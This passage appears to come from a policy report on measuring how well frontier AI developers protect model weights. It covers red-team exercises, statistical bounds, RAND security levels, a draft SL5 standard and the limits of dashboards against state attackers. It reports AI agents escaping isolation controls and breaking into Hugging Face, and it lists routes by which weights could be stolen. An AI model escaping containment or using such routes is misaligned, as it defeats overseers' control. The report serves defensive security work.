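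MITRE, the research organisation that ran the ELICIT insider trial, publishes step-by-step results for security products. In its latest round of tests, MITRE (2025) copied the methods of two attackers: Scattered Spider, a criminal group that often deceives staff, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. Eleven vendors took part, and MITRE did not rank them.

Vendors have produced their own rankings by choosing what counts as a detection. According to Techzine, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score in 2023, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% by counting steps that their products had logged without raising an alert. An analyst quoted in SecurityWeek warns that a vendor with a score of 100% may have used settings that would be unrealistic in a real company. Comparing years is also difficult because participation fell from 19 vendors in 2024 to 11 in 2025,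 according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among the vendors that withdrew (Infosecurity Magazine, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*).

These evaluations can help a developer choose a product, but they do not test the staff who have to read its alerts. The attack on the federal agency continued even though the product worked.

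### AI developers and continuous testing

Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for periodic, broadly scoped tests by independent expert red-teamers. SaferAI found little evidence in developers' safety frameworks that their protections work, but its scores do not cover test results that companies published elsewhere or shared privately. In its public review of Amazon's Nitro servers, NCC Group examined the design but did not try to steal a file.

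After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company announced that it would regularly use its own models to test the security of its research environments. Its existing security and red teams are carrying out the first assessments, and it is working towards "continuous agentic red teaming", in which AI agents search for weaknesses with less human direction. The tests will cover supporting services as well as individual systems. The agents had escaped through one such service, the package registry. OpenAI is also adding automated probes that check whether its controls still work.

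The announcement contains no results. It does not specify whether the agents will try to copy weights or whether anyone outside OpenAI will check their work.

The main benefit of such testing would be speed. If an engineer opens a route to the weights by mistake, an agent that tries every night could find it within a day. A yearly exercise would take six months on average, if it found the route at all. Frequent tests could therefore make the red-team result a leading indicator, which an annual result can hardly be. They also add a new danger, since an agent able to find a route to the weights must itself be reliably contained.

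### What ten failed attempts prove

Suppose a developer commissions ten red-team exercises and none of the teams reaches the weights. Let s be the chance that one such attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − s)^10. The 95% upper bound is the value of s at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The developer can therefore conclude, at the usual confidence level, that at most about a quarter of such attempts would succeed. The table gives this upper bound for other numbers of attempts.

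| Failed attempts, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failed attempt by a red team to steal the weights is only weak evidence that they are secure. Even after ten failed attempts, the attackers' true success rate could still be 26%. At that rate, if three equally capable attackers tried, the chance that at least one would get the weights would be 59%.

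Few companies could afford enough exercises to reach a low bound. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal year 2020 put the usual cost of one military assessment at $400,000 to $800,000. At the lower price, 299 attempts would cost about $120 million. At four a year, they would take 75 years. The developer's defences would have changed many times by then, so the early results would no longer apply.

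The calculation also assumes independent attempts. If one firm repeats the same methods ten times, the last nine tests may add almost nothing, and the bound stays close to the 95% from a single failed attempt. AI agents make this problem worse. A thousand independent failures would give a bound of 0.3%, but a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same route.

The bound applies only to attackers with the testers' skills, time and permissions, so ten failures by teams that had two weeks each set no upper limit on how often a team with a year would succeed.

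### Scope, money and gentle testers

Real thieves can use methods that testers cannot. A red team is not allowed to bribe or threaten an employee, and it needs a cloud provider's consent to attack the provider's machines. CISA notes that attack routes between organisations are rarely tested because of network ownership and legal agreements. For a developer that keeps weights with several cloud providers, these routes may be among the most important.

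Managers choose some of the restrictions on a test. They may exclude the main training cluster so that the test cannot interrupt a run, though the newest weights can be there. They may also limit testers to the company's network. The Pentagon's programme includes assessments of physical security, which made up nine of its 72 listed activities in fiscal year 2025. In 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple radio attacks had disrupted critical missions. A test confined to internet connections would have missed those attacks.

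Red teams also have smaller budgets than the attackers that matter most. An $800,000 assessment fits within RAND's limit of $1 million for an operation by a crime syndicate, but a standard operation by a leading state institution can cost up to $10 million. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported in 2022 that, even with government backing, shortages of people and resources limited its portrayal of state attackers.

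The company usually chooses and pays its testers, which gives both sides a reason to prefer an easy test. A security chief may want a clean result for the board, and a testing firm may want to be hired again. They can make the test easier without falsifying anything by agreeing to keep it short and allow many exclusions.

In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo suggested several ways to make tests harder. The company can give the team passwords that a capable attacker would probably obtain, and a description of the defences that the team would otherwise need months to work out. It can also issue a few "zero-day" cards, each of which lets the team pass one barrier as if it knew an unpublished flaw. The company cannot dismiss a successful attack because of this help, which stands in for resources that a real attacker would have.

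Nevo would also tie part of the testers' pay to success, including success at staying hidden. He had heard organisations say that their testers always got in but the defenders always caught them. Testers who aren't paid to avoid detection lose nothing by being caught, so the defenders' record is easy to achieve. He thought the testers should come from outside the company when the result is meant to reassure a government or the public.

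For each result, a board can ask how long the red team had, what was off-limits, what help it received, who chose the team and whether the security team knew about the test. A developer could publish most of this without describing any route to its weights.

### Using staged thefts to check other indicators

Despite these limits, a red-team exercise measures the outcome a board cares about, which is whether the weights can be stolen. Linking an access count or a patching time to theft requires a chain of assumptions, whereas a team that copies the dummy file has shown that a route exists. A successful attempt is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. It is valid even if the test was gentle, and it does not depend on how often real thefts happen.

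A company can also use staged thefts to check whether its other indicators give warning, because real thefts are too rare at frontier developers. At the federal agency, the web server had gone three months without a patch, which would have exceeded almost any patching limit and given warning of the first route. A patching limit would not have given warning of the second route, which began with phishing. A limit on the age of privileged passwords would have flagged the eight-year-old passwords that gave the team control of the Windows network.

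This check favours indicators of the weaknesses that testers like to use, so a developer should repeat it with different teams. The developer also has to save the indicator readings from before each exercise, because staff will start fixing the weaknesses as soon as they hear the result.

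## Expert assessments: do routine metrics reveal resistance to state attackers?

No company can hire a red team with the budget of a leading intelligence service, so a board that wants to know whether such a service could steal its weights depends on expert judgement. Some of that judgement became public in December 2026.

### The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. The newspaper got the ratings from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not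 even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report. Other outlets soon carried the story, including EconoTimes in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), but they relied on the same article, so their coverage adds no further evidence.

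Anthropic's objection has little bearing on state attackers, because the company does not claim to stop the best of them. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's report excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day chains (several unpublished flaws used one after another) from its scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard of defending against them. Whether the company fully meets SL3 remains in dispute.

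Even there, a reviewer could arrive at "just below SL3" from public documents alone, because SL3 covers insiders whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes. The company's actual defences may well exceed that standard, but only someone with internal access could confirm this.

### How experts arrive at a level

The December reviewers' method does not appear to be public, but a rating on RAND's scale needs roughly three steps.

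1. The reviewer finds out which controls the developer has, from documents, interviews or inspection.
2. The reviewer compares them with the measures RAND lists for each level.
3. The reviewer judges whether the controls work well enough that an attacker of the matching class would probably fail.

Reviewers can disagree about the comparison in step two. Suppose a level requires 40 measures and a developer clearly has 38. The other two are only partly in place, because two-party approval exempts emergency accounts and the insider-threat programme leaves out cloud providers' staff. A strict reviewer would put the developer below the level because it requires every measure, while a lenient one would say the developer had reached it with two reservations. The phrase "at or just below" may reflect a difference of this kind.

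Step three rests almost entirely on judgement, because nobody has a record of state attempts to steal frontier weights and their outcomes. Without one, nobody can check how often systems rated SL4 stop the attackers they are meant to stop, so assessors can't improve the way weather forecasters do, by comparing their forecasts with the next day's weather.

Reviewers without internal access may rate a company too low because they overlook controls it keeps secret, or too high because they credit controls that exist on paper but do not work. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a control that failed in this second way in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them", and Anthropic traced its own incidents to a misconfigured test environment at a partner. Before those discoveries, an outside reviewer would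 probably have recorded both environments as isolated.

A rating also goes out of date when attackers improve. RAND defined its classes by people, time and money, and AI is changing what attackers can do with a given budget. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes a method of running largely autonomous attacks that the company first documented in a suspected state campaign in November 2025. By September 2026, the method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. CyberScoop reports that one AI workflow aimed at network appliance software produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If a criminal group can now find unpublished flaws at that rate, a company that has not changed its defences since its last review may no longer merit the same rating. Ratings should therefore include a date and a description of the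 attacker the reviewers assumed.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's outline of SL5 into requirements that a company can build to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026, after workshops with government specialists, data-centre operators and security engineers from frontier developers. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief were among those who gave input, though according to the draft, being listed does not imply endorsement.

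The assumed attacker is OC5, RAND's most capable class. The main intended user is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models are worth more to it in internal use than as products. The central requirements are these:

- The network for developing, training and internally using the protected models has no connection to outside networks.
- Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the systems that can read the weights. Each enclave sits in one building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed.
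- A physical limit on outbound bandwidth protects the weights even if every other measure fails. Larger transfers travel on encrypted drives.
- Connections between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier cannot expose the traffic.
- Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present in the protected rooms at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

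These requirements are much easier to check than a phrase such as "highly unlikely", which G42 used in its framework, because an inspector can trace a cable or count the people in a room. They still leave room for judgement. The draft adapts US government rules for rooms that hold classified material, but uses only an "applicable subset", which depends on whether the developer fears theft alone or sabotage as well. The developer chooses the value for any requirement where the draft sets none, and the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility.

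Meeting the draft would not amount to SL5 either, because it covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and defers most other controls to later versions. It also leaves some basic questions open: whether a private company can vet staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with, and whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker at all.

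### What a state operation would change on a dashboard

Routine security metrics count known flaws and detected events, but a top state service can plan an operation that involves neither. The table lists four routes to the weights. For each, it gives the reading a board would probably see during a competent operation and a property of the system that would limit the damage.

| Route | Probable reading | Fact that limits the damage |
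|---|---|---|
| An unpublished software flaw | Backlog and patch latency unchanged, because scanners cannot look for it | No network path from outside to the weights |
| Equipment or software altered at a supplier | Unchanged; a scanner may list the altered part as up to date | Critical functions split between suppliers; only tested, signed code near the weights |
| A recruited employee | Access count unchanged; perhaps one insider flag among many false ones | A second person for every operation; a physical bandwidth limit |
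| Entry to a data centre | Unchanged, unless someone notices the intruder | Few sites; chips that keep the weights encrypted outside the processor |

Routine metrics also don't measure the attacker's motive. Anthropic noted in its August report that it is closing other ways to obtain its models' abilities, through stricter customer checks and defences against distillation. Each closed route makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive, so the chance of an attempt could rise in a quarter when every security metric improved.

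This is a strong argument against taking green indicators to mean that a system is safe, but a weaker one for ignoring them, because state attackers often do not need their best methods. An intelligence service that can use a stolen password has good reason to save a zero-day for a harder target. The BRICKSTORM intruders used valid passwords, the hackers who read US officials' email used a Microsoft key that was overdue for retirement, and CISA's red team used an unpatched server.

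Publicly known cases may exaggerate how often states break in through ordinary weaknesses, because such intrusions are presumably easier to find than those that use unknown weaknesses. But poor results on routine metrics would matter even if these cases were rare, since a state can exploit any weakness that a less capable attacker, such as a criminal, could.

Bad readings on routine metrics are stronger evidence that a developer can't resist a top state attacker than good readings are that it can. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 developers could resist such an attacker, and that 95 of those 100 have good readings. Of the other 1,900, 60% also have good readings, because any well-run company can patch quickly and answer alerts.

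| Reading | Can resist a state | Cannot | Share that can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95 | 1,140 | 7.7% |
| Bad | 5 | 760 | 0.7% |

Before seeing the dashboard, a board would have put its company's chance of being resistant at 5%. A bad reading cuts that to less than 1%, while a good reading raises it only to about 8%, which shouldn't change any decision. The figures depend on the assumptions, but the asymmetry holds whenever good readings are common among companies whose weights a state could steal.

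A successful break-in by a small team can also reveal weakness against state attackers. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. Getting into some of a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights, but a state could have taken the same first step. OpenAI's board learned more from this result than it would have from another quarter of good patching figures.

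### A year without a known theft

The absence of any known theft may also reassure boards, but how much it should reassure them depends on how likely the company would have been to notice one.

Suppose experts estimate a 30% chance that a state stole a company's weights during the past year, and a 20% chance that the company would have noticed such a theft. Of 1,000 companies in this position, 300 would have lost their weights, and 240 of those would not have noticed. Together with the 700 that had no theft, that makes 940 companies that detected nothing, of which 240, or about 26%, had lost their weights. A year without a detected theft therefore lowers the estimate by only four or five percentage points.

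Bayes' rule gives the general result. If d is the chance of noticing a theft, a quiet year multiplies the odds of a theft by 1 − d:

odds after a quiet year = odds before × (1 − d)

| Chance of noticing a theft | Estimate after a quiet year, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

To bring the estimate down to 5%, the company would need about an 88% chance of noticing. It can roughly estimate d from staged thefts, but BRICKSTORM's long dwell times suggest that its chance of noticing a state attacker could be much lower.

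Several years without a known theft do not necessarily show that the weights are safe. If a company faces a 30% chance of theft each year and notices only a fifth of thefts, always in the year they happen, then after three years with no known theft the chance that at least one has occurred is about 59%. Its security chief could truthfully report a third year without a known theft when the weights had more likely than not been stolen. The 30% is only an assumption, and a lower figure gives a less alarming result. At 5%, one year without a known theft would reduce the estimated chance that a theft occurred that year to 4%. On either assumption, a year without a known theft should change the company's estimate very little.

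### Isolation, hardware and copies

The right-hand column of the table of routes suggests that structural indicators are more useful evidence. These are facts about how a system is built that limit what an attacker can do, even if nobody has detected the attacker. For example, a slow enough link out of a weight enclave delays an intruder by months, whichever flaw they used to get in.

Isolation is the most important of these facts and the most disruptive to achieve. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen told the Financial Times companies would have to cut their systems off from external networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access. These measures could slow the development of models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an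 enclave, and that training one model across several distant sites might become infeasible because the sites would exchange too much data for the permitted links. In the draft, they speculate that the sites could instead synchronise once a day by having drives carried between them.

Isolation also conflicts with selling the model. A developer can keep an unreleased model on a closed network, but a model that serves the public needs an outside connection. Suppose a developer holds a new model's weights at two isolated sites, then on release day copies them to 40 connected data centres run by cloud providers. Patching and detection haven't changed, but the model is now far easier for a state to reach. A board would see this if it were told, for each model, how many sites hold a full copy and how many of those have an outside connection. It could then treat a release as a security decision as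 well as a commercial one.

Hardware determines how much protection is left once an attacker has physical access to the machine. The draft standard calls for chips that can keep the weights secret from the computer around them and resist physical tampering, which current products don't fully do. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and the security claims of commercial chips exclude physical attacks. These gaps support Habryka's doubt about whether a cloud provider's hardware would stop the provider's own experts. Many sites with the same chip may also share one weakness, so a state that learned to defeat the chip at one site could use the method at all of them.

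Structural facts change slowly, so they give little warning when security worsens from one week to the next. They change mostly when somebody grants an exception, such as a temporary cable for a repair or a second copy of the weights for a partner. A board can track the number of these exceptions and the age of the oldest, both of which can change between meetings.

Readiness is another measurement that can change early. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Chip makers need years to add a security feature, and a shielded building takes a long time to plan. A board could therefore ask how many months its company would need today to move its most dangerous model into an SL5 facility. If the answer is 36 months now and still 36 months a year later, the company has made no progress toward SL5, even if it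 patched many servers during that year.

### Inspection by outsiders

A structural fact is only as reliable as the person who checked it, because someone has to trace the connections, try to send data out and look for copies missing from the register. The SL5 draft allows the company's security chief to accredit the building, in which case the chief would be judging a result they are responsible for.

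Reviews on paper are a limited substitute because they can find gaps in a company's reasoning but not, for example, a cable that the company has forgotten. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms under which METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. The review covered the behaviour of the company's models, not weight security. The three reviewers used only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any passage, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

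METR's staff expected later reviews to have different terms, and Anthropic has since given METR's researchers the same system access as employees. Inspectors of weight security with comparable access could answer the objection Anthropic made in December. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would go further and place independent examiners permanently inside AI companies, as in bank and nuclear supervision. The Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work. Examiners would add a few people to the access list, but this is a small drawback if they inspect alongside an employee and never hold permissions of their own.

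Some of the companies' critics want the government to impose such duties. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". OpenAI has also asked governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, though it and Neuberger may have very different requirements in mind. Without independent on-site inspections, outsiders would have to rely on a company's own account of whether it had met a security requirement.

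### What governments know

An intelligence service can learn things that no inspection of the developer would find, such as that a foreign agency has compromised a chip supplier, that recruiters are approaching the developer's engineers, or that a copy of the weights is running in a laboratory abroad. Rosen argued that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and from the government's specialist expertise.

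Such knowledge would also make the absence of a warning more informative. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an intelligence service has its own 30% chance of discovering a theft, independent of the company's 20%, and always tells the company. The chance that at least one of them discovers the theft is then 44%, and a quiet year lowers the estimate from 30% to about 19% instead of 26%. But a service may keep a discovery secret to protect its source, and a company that does not know whether it would be told learns nothing from the lack of a warning. A board should therefore ask what the government has agreed to pass on, and how quickly, before it takes any reassurance from not being warned.

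Companies seem to need the state most for staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of internal clearance, with interviews of references and intensive monitoring at the top, and regard this as the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance. They leave open whether it is enough against a foreign intelligence service that has prepared a candidate for years. They suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers as remedies, all of which need a government's cooperation.

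Plans for that cooperation are at an early stage. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists lasting collaboration between the US government and frontier developers among the project's expected outcomes, along with joint research through agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Until such arrangements exist, a developer has to estimate its chance of being a target from public information. The people best placed to correct that estimate work for governments, which may not be free to share what they know with the developer.
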